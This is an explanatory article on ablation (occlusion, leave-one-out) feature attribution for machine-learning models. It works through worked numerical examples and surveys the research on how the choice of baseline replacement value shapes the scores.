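# Perturbation and ablation attribution: measuring feature importance by replacing inputs with a neutral baseline

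## What the ablation score is and how it is computed

Ablation attribution is a way of explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. A researcher replaces one part of the input, such as an image patch or a word, with a value meant to carry no information, then runs the model again. The change in the output is that part's score. Repeating this for every part gives a list of scores or, for an image, a coloured map. The parts with the largest scores mattered most to the prediction. Researchers also call the operation occlusion, mostly for images, or leave-one-out.

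A neural network computes its output through many layers of arithmetic on learned numbers, often millions of them, and nobody can tell from those numbers why it labelled a given photograph "dog". High accuracy does not show that a model relies on the right features. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) points out that training images in medical diagnosis contain artefacts of image quality and labelling that have nothing to do with the disease, and that a model can come to depend on them. Ablation is one way to check what a model depends on. It requires only the ability to run the model on altered inputs, not access to its internals.

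### The definition

Treat the trained model as a function f that takes an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and gives back one number. Each xᵢ is a feature, the unit that gets a score: a pixel, an image patch, a column of a table, a word, a passage. The baseline b = (b₁, …, bₙ) is a second input of the same shape, which stands for the absence of the features. To ablate feature i is to put bᵢ in the place of xᵢ and leave everything else alone. The ablation score is then

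aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ).

The same definition applies to a set of features G, whose score is f(x) minus the output after replacing all the features in G with their baseline values at once. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S keep their original values, and let N be the set of all features. The score of feature i is then v(N) − v(N without i), and the total change from ablating every feature, f(x) − f(b), is v(N) − v(∅).

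The score is positive if replacing the feature with its baseline value lowered the output, meaning that the feature's actual value raised the output relative to the baseline, and negative if the replacement raised the output. Negative scores are fairly common in practice. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) set the pixels of a handwritten digit image to zero one after another, starting with the lowest-scored ones, and the network's output for the digit went up. Maps usually colour positive scores red and negative ones blue.

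A score of zero is harder to interpret. The model may not use the feature, but the feature may also already equal its baseline value, so replacing it changes nothing, or another feature may be enough to produce the same output.

### A linear example

Imagine a model that estimates the monthly rent of a flat in euros as

f = 300 + 10 × (area in square metres) − 20 × (distance from the centre in kilometres) + 15 × (floor).

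The flat has 70 square metres, lies 8 kilometres out and is on the third floor, so the estimate is 300 + 700 − 160 + 45 = 885. The baseline is a typical flat in the city, which has 50 square metres, lies 5 kilometres out and is also on the third floor. Its estimate is 745, so the total change from the baseline is 140.

We now ablate one feature at a time. With the area set to 50, the output drops to 685, so the score for area is 885 − 685 = 200. With the distance set to 5, the output rises to 945, so the score for distance is 885 − 945 = −60. The floor is the same in both flats, so its score is 0, even though the model uses it. The three scores add up to 200 − 60 + 0 = 140, which equals the total change.

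In any linear model f(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, replacing xᵢ with bᵢ changes only one term, so the score is wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ). The scores of all features sum to f(x) − f(b), and the score of a group is the sum of its members' scores. In nonlinear models, the scores generally don't sum to the total change, because the effect of one feature can depend on the others. The scores also depend on b. With a baseline area of zero, the 70 square metres would have scored 700 instead of 200.

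### Which number to explain

Unlike the rent model, which has one output, a classifier has one for each class, and there are several ways to reduce these to the single number that the definition requires. The network computes a logit for each class, a raw score z that can be any real number. It then uses the softmax formula to turn the logits into probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The probability of class c is e^(z_c) divided by the sum of e^(z_k) over all classes k. The log-probability of c is the logarithm of this probability, and it equals z_c minus the logarithm of the same sum.

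In their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take f to be the logit of the class of interest. Others use the probability p, or the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The choice can change which feature ranks highest. Suppose that a classifier has only two classes, dog and cat, and that ablating two features of a photograph gives the following (invented) numbers.

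| Input | Dog logit | Cat logit | Probability of dog | Score on dog logit | Score on probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4 | 2 | 0.88 | | |
| Fur ablated | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 2 | 0 |
| Muzzle ablated | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.38 |

Fur is the more important feature when the score is computed on the logit, but it has no importance when the score is computed on the probability. Fur is evidence for either animal, so removing it lowers both logits equally and leaves the probability unchanged. The muzzle separates dogs from cats, and only the probability reflects this. Both rankings are valid, because the logit is the right output for finding what supports "dog" by itself, and the probability is the right output for finding what puts "dog" ahead of the alternatives.

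For a given class and input, probability, log-probability and log-odds rise and fall together, so they rank features in the same order from the most positive score to the most negative. They can give different orders when features are ranked by absolute score. Suppose the log-odds start at 2, and removing one feature lowers them to 0 while removing another raises them to 5. The second change is larger in log-odds (3 versus 2) but smaller in probability (0.11 versus 0.38). Probability compresses changes most when the prediction is confident. A fall in log-odds from 8 to 6 lowers the probability by only about 0.002, so a map of probability changes can look almost empty where a map of log-odds changes would not.

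### Running the procedure

With these choices in view, the whole algorithm is short.

1. Choose the output f, for instance the logit of the predicted class.
2. Divide the input into n features.
3. Choose a baseline value for each feature.
4. Run the model once on the intact input and keep f(x).
5. For each feature, make a copy of the input with that feature at its baseline value, run the model on the copy, and subtract the result from f(x).
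6. Draw each score at the place of its feature.

Each ablated copy starts from the intact input, so two features are replaced together only if they belong to the same group. Scoring n features takes n + 1 runs of the model, one on the intact input and one for each feature. A table with twenty columns therefore needs only 21 runs. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, and scoring each of them takes 50,177 runs. Cutting the same image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels reduces this to 196 features and 197 runs, but produces a coarser map. The size of the squares also affects where the high scores fall.

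Captum, Meta's open-source library for explaining PyTorch models, implements feature ablation. The class described in its *Feature Ablation* documentation takes the model, the input, the baselines and a target, which is the index of the output to explain. If the user gives no baselines, it uses zero. By default, it treats every number in the input as a separate feature, so a colour image with three numbers per pixel has three times as many features as pixels.

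To score larger units, the user passes a feature mask, an array of the same shape as the input in which positions with the same integer form one group. In the documentation's example, a 4 by 4 input has 16 features and needs 17 runs without a mask. With a mask that assigns the integers 0 to 3 to its four 2 by 2 corners, it has 4 features and needs 5 runs. Captum then writes each group's score at every position in the group, which is convenient for plotting but can mislead when summed. If a corner has a score of 0.2, that value appears four times in the result, so adding up the whole array counts the corner four times.

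Captum's source code follows the definition closely. For each feature, it builds a mask m that is 1 where the feature is and 0 elsewhere, forms the altered input x × (1 − m) + b × m, runs the model on it, and subtracts the new output from the output for the intact input. Users can also stack k altered copies into one batch, which reduces the number of model calls to n/k, rounded up, plus one for the intact input. The amount of arithmetic stays the same, but a graphics processor processes a batch faster than the same copies one by one.

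Dividing an image into separate squares can split an object between two of them. The usual remedy is to slide a window across the image in steps smaller than its width, so that successive positions overlap. Each pixel's score is then the average of the output changes from all the windows that covered it. Captum provides this variant as Occlusion.

PyTorch's tutorial *Model Interpretability using Captum* applies sliding-window ablation to a photograph of a dog and a cat, with "Labrador" as the target class. The window is 45 by 45 pixels, the step is 9 pixels, and the baseline is zero, which is grey after the usual rescaling of colours. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, these settings give 21 positions in each direction, or 441 altered images, and 25 windows cover each pixel away from the edges. Moving the window by one pixel at a time would give 32,400 altered images. The tutorial advises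 making the window large enough to change the object's appearance.

### Grey squares on photographs

The standard reference for the method on images is Zeiler and Fergus (2014), *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They had trained a convolutional network, which applies small learned filters across an image, on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They wanted to know if such a model really locates the object in the picture or gets by on the surroundings. So they moved a grey square over test images and recorded the probability of the correct class for every position of the square. (Their maps plot the probability that remains, so the important regions are the low ones; subtracting each value from the intact probability gives the ablation score.)

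In an image of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the network's prediction stayed "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball visible. In a picture of a car labeled "car wheel", covering the wheel lowered the score for that label the most. Zeiler and Fergus concluded from examples like these that the network is highly sensitive to local structure and does not rely on the broad scene alone. The paper shows three photographs, so this is more a demonstration than a measurement of how often networks behave that way.

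The same three photographs make a good case for ablation over looking at activity inside the network. For each image, Zeiler and Fergus also found the feature map (the grid of responses of one learned filter) with the strongest response in the top convolutional layer. In the car picture, that map responded to text on the car, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. In a picture of an Afghan hound with people, the strongest map responded to the faces, but the output depended on the dog. A strong response to part of an image doesn't guarantee that the output depends on it, but removing that part of the image and rerunning the model tests this directly.

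"Ablation" can also mean removing part of a model or its input and then retraining, which causes confusion. The "ablation study" in the same paper by Zeiler and Fergus removes whole layers from the network and trains what is left from scratch. Statisticians do something similar with input columns when they delete a column, train a new model without it and compare the errors. They call this leave-one-covariate-out, or sometimes "feature ablation". The ablation score, by contrast, is computed on the trained model with its learned numbers fixed, and the result can be very different. Suppose a table contains a person's height in both centimetres and inches, and the model uses only the centimetres. Ablating the centimetres in the trained model changes its output a lot, but deleting that column and retraining changes almost nothing, because the new model learns to use the inches.

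### Ablation and the gradient

A common alternative that takes much less computation is the gradient, the collection of slopes ∂f/∂xᵢ, each of which is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount. One forward and one backward pass through a network compute the slopes for all features, however many there are. But slopes and ablation scores measure different things, as an example from Ancona and colleagues shows.

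Suppose a person's capital in ten years is C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar in the second investment adds almost ten times as much capital as an extra dollar in the first. If the person puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the final capital is 115,000. Ablating each investment to zero gives contributions of 105,000 and 10,000, so the first investment now ranks higher. (The paper by Ancona and colleagues gives the second contribution as 1,000, a misprint, since its own total requires 10,000.) The gradient is useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, while the ablation score measures how much of the final capital came from each investment. Ancona and colleagues call attributions like the gradient local and those like the ablation score global, and they consider global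 attributions usually more desirable for an explanation.

There is an exact relation between the two. Move feature i gradually from bᵢ to xᵢ with the other features fixed, and the slopes met along the way accumulate to the full change in output. So, for a model that has slopes at all,

aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ between bᵢ and xᵢ).

In a linear model, the slope is the same everywhere, so the ablation score is the slope times the distance from the baseline. In a nonlinear model, the slope at x may be very different from the average slope between the baseline and x. For example, f(x) = min(x, 1) rises until x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, but with a baseline of 0 the ablation score is 1 − 0 = 1, which is the average slope of ½ times the distance of 2. Sarpong and Commey list this as a known defect of raw gradients called saturation, where a feature can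 make a large difference to the prediction and still have a gradient near zero. Ablation avoids the problem by measuring the whole change in output between the baseline and the actual value. It also works on models without useful slopes, such as decision trees.

Perturbation methods are slow. Ancona and colleagues report that they can take hours for a single image, though that figure is from 2017 and comes from a more elaborate method than replacing patches with grey.

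### What kind of question the score settles

The logic of ablation is much older than machine learning. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces it to philosopher John Stuart Mill's "method of difference". If two situations are alike in every respect except one, and an outcome occurs in only one of them, then that difference is the cause of the outcome or an indispensable part of that cause. Psychologists use the term "subtractive counterfactual" for the everyday version, in which people judge whether an event mattered by imagining the same story without it. An ablation score applies this reasoning to a model's inputs and expresses the result as a number.

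Ablation is a very well-controlled experiment on the model. The researcher controls the entire input, changes one thing and can usually repeat the run with an identical result. In that sense the score is a causal fact about f for the chosen replacement, but not about the world that f is supposed to describe. Covert and colleagues give this warning, as do Sarpong and Commey.

A model might predict a patient's risk of death from hospital records that include whether doctors ordered continuous monitoring. Doctors order it for the sickest patients, so the model has learned to associate it with high risk. Ablating that column lowers the predicted risk, so monitoring gets a large positive score. The score is good evidence that the model relies on the doctors' judgement of how ill the patient is, but not that switching off the monitor would make the patient safer. This reliance matters to anyone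 who plans to use the model in place of the doctors' judgement.

### Three choices

Many other explanation methods also remove features and observe how the model's output changes. Covert and colleagues counted 26 and showed that three choices specify each one: how to remove features, which model behaviour to explain, and how to summarise the effects, either as a score for each feature or as a set of influential features. The usual ablation score replaces features with fixed values, explains a single prediction, and scores each feature (or group) by the effect of removing it alone.

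Changing one of the choices gives a related method. Someone who knows the correct label can explain the model's error instead of its prediction. The output f is then the negative of the error, so a positive score means that removing the feature increased the error, and therefore that the feature made the prediction more accurate. Averaging the error over a whole dataset gives a ranking of features for the model in general instead of for one input. The choices are independent, so they can be combined in any way, and the paper tests more than 60 new combinations.

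The choice of summary has the largest effect on how much computation the score requires. Removing one feature at a time requires n altered inputs for n features. The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over all orders in which the features could be added, which in principle requires running the model on all 2ⁿ subsets of features. For 20 features, that is 1,048,576 runs, compared with 21 for plain ablation (the original input and 20 altered ones). The extra runs provide information about how features act together, which removing them one at a time leaves out.

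The first choice, how to remove part of the input, is awkward because most models cannot run with a piece missing. A network for images of 224 by 224 pixels needs a number at every pixel, so removing a patch means replacing it with other values.

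## Choosing a single neutral replacement value

Researchers want the replacement value to be neutral, but they use the word for different properties that often conflict. A neutral value may be uninformative about the original feature, typical of the data, or one for which the model's output favours no answer over another.

Suppose a bank uses a model that gives the log-odds that an applicant will repay a loan as f = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 2, with both amounts in thousands of euros. The bank lends if f is above zero, which means the probability of repayment is above 0.5. One applicant has an income of 45 and debts of 8, so f = 4.5 − 1.6 − 2 = 0.9. The applicant's ablation scores depend on the baseline as follows.

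| Baseline | Income | Debt | f(b) | Probability of repaying | Score for income | Score for debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 | 4.5 | −1.6 |
| Average applicant | 50 | 5 | 2 | 0.88 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Borderline applicant | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Rich applicant with heavy debts | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0.50 | −5.5 | 6.4 |

All four baselines are uninformative because the bank would use the same values for every applicant. The model treats the row of zeros as a person with no income, whom the bank would turn down, rather than as a blank form. The average applicant is typical but far from borderline, since most applicants can repay. The last baseline is borderline only because a very large income offsets very large debts, and hardly any applicants look like that.

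Every row uses the same applicant and model, but the scores change greatly with the baseline. Income has a larger absolute score than debt when the baseline is all zeros, and a smaller one when it is the average applicant. Debt counts against the applicant when the baseline is the average applicant, and in the applicant's favour when it is the borderline case. In a linear model, a feature's score is wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), so its sign changes when bᵢ passes xᵢ. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022), a study of regression models in geoscience, argues that attribution is ill-defined without a baseline, even for simple models. For instance, multiplying each weight by the feature's value is correct only for a baseline of zero.

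### What each fixed value removes and adds

Zero is a very common choice. In an unprocessed image it means black, but in data standardised so that each feature has a mean of zero, it means the average value. Two papers that both report a "zero baseline" may therefore differ, with one using black squares and the other grey. Black removes the colour and texture of a patch but adds a dark shape with sharp edges. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, warn that several blacked-out regions together can form a line, which the network may respond to as a new pattern. Zero can also be meaningful in the data, as in radar images, which contain dark shadows. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) therefore uses weak noise that doesn't resemble the target, the background or the shadow.

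The mean of each feature is a moderate value, but together the means can form an impossible input. If 30% of applicants own a home, the mean of that column is 0.3, a value that no applicant has. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) similarly warns that the mean state of a physical system with many variables may never occur. The mean is also skewed towards the most common class. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), a study of tumour detection on microscope slides, gives this as a reason for taking its baselines from tumour-free slides.

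The channel minimum, the lowest value in each colour or sensor channel, is roughly equivalent to black in data where zero is not a valid reading. But it is always an extreme value, and in satellite images used to map floods it can look like water.

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. It removes edges and fine texture without adding hard borders, but it leaves broad shapes and colours in place. A patch of clear sky looks almost the same after blurring, so its score is usually close to zero even if the model depends on the sky.

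Replacing pixels with random noise removes both shapes and colours, but it adds a harsh texture, and the score varies from one draw to the next. For brain recordings, *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses noise with the same mean and variance as the training data, which keeps the signal's typical range but destroys its patterns over time. Its other baseline is a flat line of zeros, which represents the absence of a signal.

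Some researchers add noise to the original value instead of replacing it. In a linear model, adding noise between 0 and 1 to feature i changes the output by wᵢ/2 on average, whatever xᵢ is, so the change depends only on the feature's weight and not on its contribution, wᵢxᵢ. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, use this to show that even linear models have no single best ranking of features on a deletion test, which removes features in order of their scores and records how fast the output falls. Ranking features by wᵢxᵢ is optimal if the test sets them to zero, but ranking them by wᵢ is optimal if it adds noise. These rankings are opposites in the earlier example of the two investments.

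### The blind spot

Every fixed value also has a blind spot, which is why the floor scored zero in the rent example. If xᵢ = bᵢ, ablating feature i gives back x itself, and

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x) = 0

for every model f, including one whose output depends on nothing but feature i. The same goes for a patch in which every pixel has its baseline value. With a black baseline, then, black pixels can never get credit. Nearly black pixels usually get little, because if the output changes by at most L per unit of xᵢ, the size of the score can't exceed L × |xᵢ − bᵢ|.

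Suppose a picture has two black pixels (value 0) that form the object and two white pixels (value 1) that form the background, and a model adds up the darkness, f = (1 − x₁) + (1 − x₂) + (1 − x₃) + (1 − x₄) = 2. A pixel's score is the drop in f when the baseline value replaces that pixel. With a black baseline, each black pixel scores 0 and each white pixel scores 2 − 3 = −1, so the map marks the background as evidence against the prediction. With a white baseline, each black pixel scores 2 − 1 = 1 and each white pixel scores 0, so the map marks the object as evidence for the prediction. Both maps are correct, but someone who expects the map to show the object will find the black-baseline map confusing.

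The current discussion of baselines largely starts with *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), which studied integrated gradients, a related method that moves all features together from the baseline to the input and adds up the slopes along the way. With a black baseline, the method's map for a photograph of a killer whale did not highlight the whale's black parts. The paper also gives the example of a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal but gets a score of zero if the baseline is zero. Ablation has the same blind spot because both scores contain the factor xᵢ − bᵢ, which is zero when a feature equals its baseline.

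One possible remedy is to move every pixel to whichever end of the brightness range is farther from its original value, so that no pixel equals its baseline. But the result is a stark negative of the picture in which the object may still be easy to recognise, so the baseline still carries information. A baseline of random noise matches the original pixels only by chance, but those matches leave specks in the attribution map.

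Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on 1,000 images by replacing the highest-scored pixels and recording the logit of the correct class. Uniform noise and a version that averages over training images beat most of the others. Blur did equally well when the test replaced pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a test can favour a baseline that resembles how it removes pixels. The researchers did not name a best baseline.

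Later comparisons have not found a consistently best baseline either. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) evaluated integrated gradients on 500 photographs and reported scores of 0.16 with a zero baseline, 0.27 with the mean colour and 0.30 with blur (higher is better). *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested twelve baselines on two image networks and found that their effects depended on the network. On one network, blur did worse than zero on the deletion test (0.564 against 0.537, where lower is better), and five constant colours all scored between 0.536 and 0.539.

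These numbers do not apply directly to ablation, because integrated gradients runs the model on blends of the entire image with the baseline, while ablating one patch leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

### Removing information without leaving the data

Picard and colleagues measured the trade-off between making a baseline uninformative and keeping it typical, using networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tried 11 baselines, including noise, constant values, shuffled pixels and versions that keep part of the image's frequency content. As they gradually replaced an image with the baseline, they used the fall in the logits to measure how much information was lost. They measured how unusual the altered image was by the distance between its activations inside the network and those of the nearest training image.

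Fixed baselines that lowered the logits more also moved the images further from the training data, and none did well on both measures. The baselines weren't neutral either, since the networks still confidently predicted a class in most cases when given an image made up entirely of baseline values. A fall in the logits is an imperfect measure of lost information because an unusual input can also lower them, which may explain part of the trade-off.

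How much of the image is replaced also matters. Picard and colleagues compared the deletion test with the insertion test, which starts from the baseline alone and restores the highest-scored pixels first. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images still close to it. Their experiments evaluated tests of attribution methods, not ablation scores, but the replacement operation is the same. Ablating one small patch resembles the first steps of deletion, so it should produce images closer to the training data than methods that remove most of the image do.

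They also propose their own baseline, an image optimised for one particular network. Each frequency keeps its average strength in the dataset, and an optimiser adjusts only the phases, which determine where the patterns fall. The optimiser minimises ‖h(b)‖², the sum of the squares of the activations h(b) that the baseline b produces in the network's second-to-last layer. If h(b) = 0, the logits consist only of the last layer's constant terms. The resulting images differ a lot between networks, so what counts as an empty image depends on the model.

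In their experiments, this baseline removed information more efficiently than the fixed ones while staying closer to the training data. However, the optimiser may not reach zero activation, and the constant terms can still favour some classes. Zero activation is also a property of the whole baseline image, but ablation inserts only a patch of it into a photograph.

Picard and colleagues argue that a baseline should not depend on the image it replaces. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A generative model that fills gaps plausibly will replace the snow with more snow, so the output will barely change and the snow will receive almost no attribution.

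### Healthy versions of the same patient

Some medical researchers instead want a baseline that stays as close to the image as possible. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, point out that some diseases show up as an absence. In pressure recordings of the oesophagus, for instance, a missing muscle contraction appears as low values. A baseline of zero then matches the disease, so the method gives little or no importance to the values that indicate it.

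One proposal for medical images sets three conditions for a baseline: the classifier's output for the disease should be near neutral, the baseline should be a plausible medical image, and it should be close to the patient's own image. The ideal is an image of the same patient without the disease. Since that image is rarely available, one of two generative models produces an approximation, called a counterfactual. A variational autoencoder compresses the patient's image into a short code, shifts the code towards what the classifier labels healthy, and decodes it. A diffusion model adds noise to the image, then removes it while steering towards healthy images.

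The table gives the share of the attribution that fell outside the annotated diseased region, so lower is better. All scores come from integrated gradients.

| Baseline | Oesophageal pressure | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Blur | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Uniform noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| A random healthy image from the training data | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
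| Healthy version, autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Healthy version, diffusion | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

A healthy version of the patient's own image is the best baseline in every column, though its lead over blur on chest X-rays is small. Healthy images of other people help much less, so the benefit comes mostly from matching the patient. Even with the best baselines, more than half of the attribution lies outside the diseased region.

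This measure compares the map with the annotation, but the classifier may not rely on the annotated region. Geiger and colleagues checked this by removing all scores outside that region from the zero-baseline map, then replacing pixels in the order of the remaining scores. If the classifier relied mainly on the annotated region, its confidence should have dropped quickly, but it did not on any of the three datasets. The classifier may use information elsewhere in the image, or the replacements may have distorted its predictions. Geiger and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations, so they did not use such tests to judge the baselines.

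Geiger and colleagues prove that if the baseline is a perfect healthy version of the patient's image, identical except where the disease is, every pixel outside the diseased area scores exactly zero. This uses the blind spot deliberately. But if the classifier has learned to recognise a hospital's label in the corner of its X-rays, and the healthy version keeps that label, the label scores zero however much the classifier depends on it. A healthy baseline is therefore useful for identifying which signs of disease influenced the prediction, but poorly suited to checking whether the model used the disease at all. The same limitation applies to ablation.

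### A baseline at the decision threshold

Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, define neutrality by the output alone for models that inform a yes-or-no decision. An output value α is neutral if the decision depends on whether the model's output is above or below it. For a classifier that gives probabilities, they use α = 0.5 and look for an input b whose output f(b) equals α.

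There are usually infinitely many such inputs, and they can produce different attributions. The bank's two baselines with an output of 0.5 give income scores of 0.5 and −5.5. Izzo and colleagues narrow the choice by setting every feature to an equally favourable point in its own distribution. For a single-layer model, features with positive weights take their p-th quantile and features with negative weights take their (1 − p)-th. At p = 0.3, the bank's baseline would combine the 30th percentile of income with the 70th percentile of debt. This requirement excludes the rich applicant with heavy debts, whose income is at a favourable extreme and whose debt is at an unfavourable one. Raising p from 0 to 1 moves the output continuously from its lowest value to its highest, so some p gives an output of α. A computer can find it by trying increasing values of p.

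In networks with more layers, raising a feature can increase the output in one context and lower it in another, so the simple search no longer works. Izzo and colleagues break the network into many single-layer models and search backwards from the output, which produces several baselines instead of one. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

They tested the method with Shapley values on synthetic data and on credit-card defaults. Only with their threshold baseline did the absolute log-odds fall steadily to zero on both datasets as features were removed. This result is nearly guaranteed by construction, since the log-odds are zero at a probability of 0.5. They also ran a more independent test, which retrains the model without the top-ranked features. In that test, averaging over the dataset did best on the synthetic data, ahead of both zero and the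 threshold baseline, but the threshold baseline did best on the credit data.

The method is less useful for plain ablation than for Shapley values. With a baseline at the threshold, f(x) − f(b) is how far the case is from a different decision, and Shapley values divide that distance among the features. Ablation scores don't involve f(b), and they generally don't add up to that distance unless the model is linear. *FRInGe* (2026), a variant of integrated gradients, takes the idea further by defining its reference point as a distribution over predictions, so nobody has to pick a reference input by hand.

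### Learning a baseline for each feature

Ren and colleagues look for the baseline that makes the model's behaviour simplest to describe in terms of interactions. The interaction J(S) is the part of the output due to all the features in S acting together, excluding the effects of any smaller subset. For two features p and q, J({p, q}) = v({p, q}) − v({p}) − v({q}) + v(∅).

Ren and colleagues give the example f = (x_p − 2)(x_q − 3), with x_p = 3 and x_q = 4, so that f = 1. With the baseline (2, 3), the output is zero unless both features have their original values, so the whole prediction is one interaction of size 1. With the baseline (1, 1), the same prediction is the sum of a constant of 2, separate effects of −4 for p and −3 for q, and an interaction of 6, which is a much more complicated description. The ablation scores for p and q are 1 and 1 with the first baseline, and 2 and 3 with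 the second. They prove that in a product of this kind, m wrong baseline values can split one interaction into as many as 2ᵐ.

So they choose b to minimise the number of interactions above a small threshold. Counting all of them is infeasible for large inputs. Wrong baselines tend to break large interactions into many small ones, so they instead penalise the effect of adding a feature when only a few others are present. They start from zeros or the data mean and adjust each feature's baseline by gradient descent. Both starting points led to similar baselines.

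To compare baselines, they masked random parts of images and measured the strength of the interactions that remained or appeared. They reported this strength relative to the original image, after subtracting the level found in pure noise. On handwritten digits, the ratio was 1.17 for zero, 0.30 for the mean, 0.42 for blur and 0.22 for the learned baseline. On small colour photographs, it was 0.66 for zero, 0.80 for the mean, 0.73 for blur and 0.12 for the learned baseline. Lower ratios are better, so the mean was the best of the three fixed choices on digits and the worst on photographs. They tested only 20 images from each dataset, and the learned baseline had an advantage because its training objective resembles the measure.

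The method also recovered about 98% of the known "off" values in 100 made-up formulas, where a value counted as correct if it was closer to the right one of 0 and 1. But a trained network has no list of correct off values to check against. These experiments can't establish that the simplest description is the right one, which remains an assumption.

Ren and colleagues evaluated Shapley values, but a poorly chosen baseline can distort the ablation scores of different features. One of their formulas contains the term −1.98 × x₆ × (x₄ − 0.94), with x₄ = x₆ = 1. Changing the baseline of x₄ from 0.94 to zero moves the Shapley value of x₆ from −0.06 to 0.87, which has the wrong sign, because the Shapley value also counts the effect of x₆ when x₄ is zero. The ablation score of x₆ stays at −0.12 because x₄ keeps its original value. But the ablation score of x₄ goes from −0.12 to −1.98, which exaggerates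 its effect more than sixteenfold.

### Compared with what?

Sarpong and Commey argue that no baseline is neutral and none has to be, because each one just specifies a comparison. They consider dependence on the baseline a failure only if researchers present the scores as the only correct ones or don't state which baseline they used.

The reply works well when people already have a comparison in mind. A bank manager who asks why an applicant looks riskier than usual needs a comparison with the average applicant, while an applicant who was nearly refused may want a comparison with a borderline one. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) compares heart recordings with a recording taken at rest. For weather and climate, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* suggests using the average for that day of the year, a reference forecast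 or another run of the same simulation, depending on the aim. In these cases, the scores differ because the questions differ, so they do not conflict.

Disclosing the baseline helps less when someone wants to know whether the model uses a feature at all, because a black pixel's score of zero is just as misleading when readers know the baseline was black. One precaution is to repeat the procedure with a second baseline that differs from the first at every feature, such as white after black. For n features, this takes only 2n + 1 runs instead of n + 1. If either score is nonzero, the output depends on the feature. Two zeros don't prove that it doesn't, because another feature may compensate for the one replaced.

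The reply also assumes that the model's output on the altered input is meaningful, but a grey square can itself shift the prediction. If the square covers a dog's ear, people usually want to know what the model would have predicted without the ear, not how the ear compares with a grey square. Many different things could have been in the ear's place, so a researcher can try many replacements and average the results.

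## Averaging over many replacement values

A researcher can remove a patient's weight from the input of a risk model by replacing it with other patients' weights, one at a time, and averaging the model's outputs. This is called marginal removal if the weights are drawn from all patients, and conditional removal if they are drawn only from patients who resemble this one in height, age and the other features.

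Let x_S be the original values of the features that stay, and let r stand for possible values of the features that go. The model's output with only S present is then

marginal removal: v(S) = Σ p(r) × f(x_S, r)

conditional removal: v(S) = Σ p(r | x_S) × f(x_S, r)

where the sums run over all values of r. The weight p(r) is how often r occurs in the data, and p(r | x_S) is how often it occurs among cases that share the values x_S. The ablation score of feature i is still v(N) − v(N without i), which is now f(x) minus an average. A fixed baseline fits the same formula with all the weight on one value, as Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, point out.

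In practice, a sample replaces the full sum.

1. Run the model on the intact input and keep f(x).
2. Draw K replacement values for feature i. For marginal removal, pick K rows of the data at random and copy their values of feature i. For conditional removal, copy only from rows that match x on the other features, or sample from a model that predicts feature i from them.
3. Put each replacement into its own copy of x and run the model on all K copies.
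4. Average the K outputs and subtract the average from f(x).

Scoring n features with K replacements each takes nK + 1 model runs. A table with twenty columns and 100 replacements per column needs 2,001 runs, compared with 21 for a fixed baseline. To remove a group of features marginally, the researcher copies the whole group from a single row, so the replacements are consistent with each other, though they may not be consistent with the features that stay.

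Since f(x) is the same in every comparison, the marginal score is also the average of the scores from using each sampled row as a fixed baseline. The choice of rows therefore determines what the prediction is compared with, just as the choice of baseline did. For example, taking rows only from older men explains an older man's predicted risk of death relative to other older men (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*).

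### Average output and average input

Averaging the outputs can give a very different score from inserting the average value. Suppose f(x) = x², where x is −1 or 1 equally often, and the input is x = 1. The mean of x is 0, so replacing x with its mean gives a score of 1² − 0² = 1. The average output over the two possible replacements is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, so averaging the outputs gives a score of 1 − 1 = 0.

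Averaging compares the input with values that occur, unlike the mean baseline, and because these values all produce the same output, x gets a score of zero. This score is correct in the sense that learning the value of x doesn't change what we should expect the model to predict. But f depends only on x, so a zero from averaging doesn't show that the model ignores a feature.

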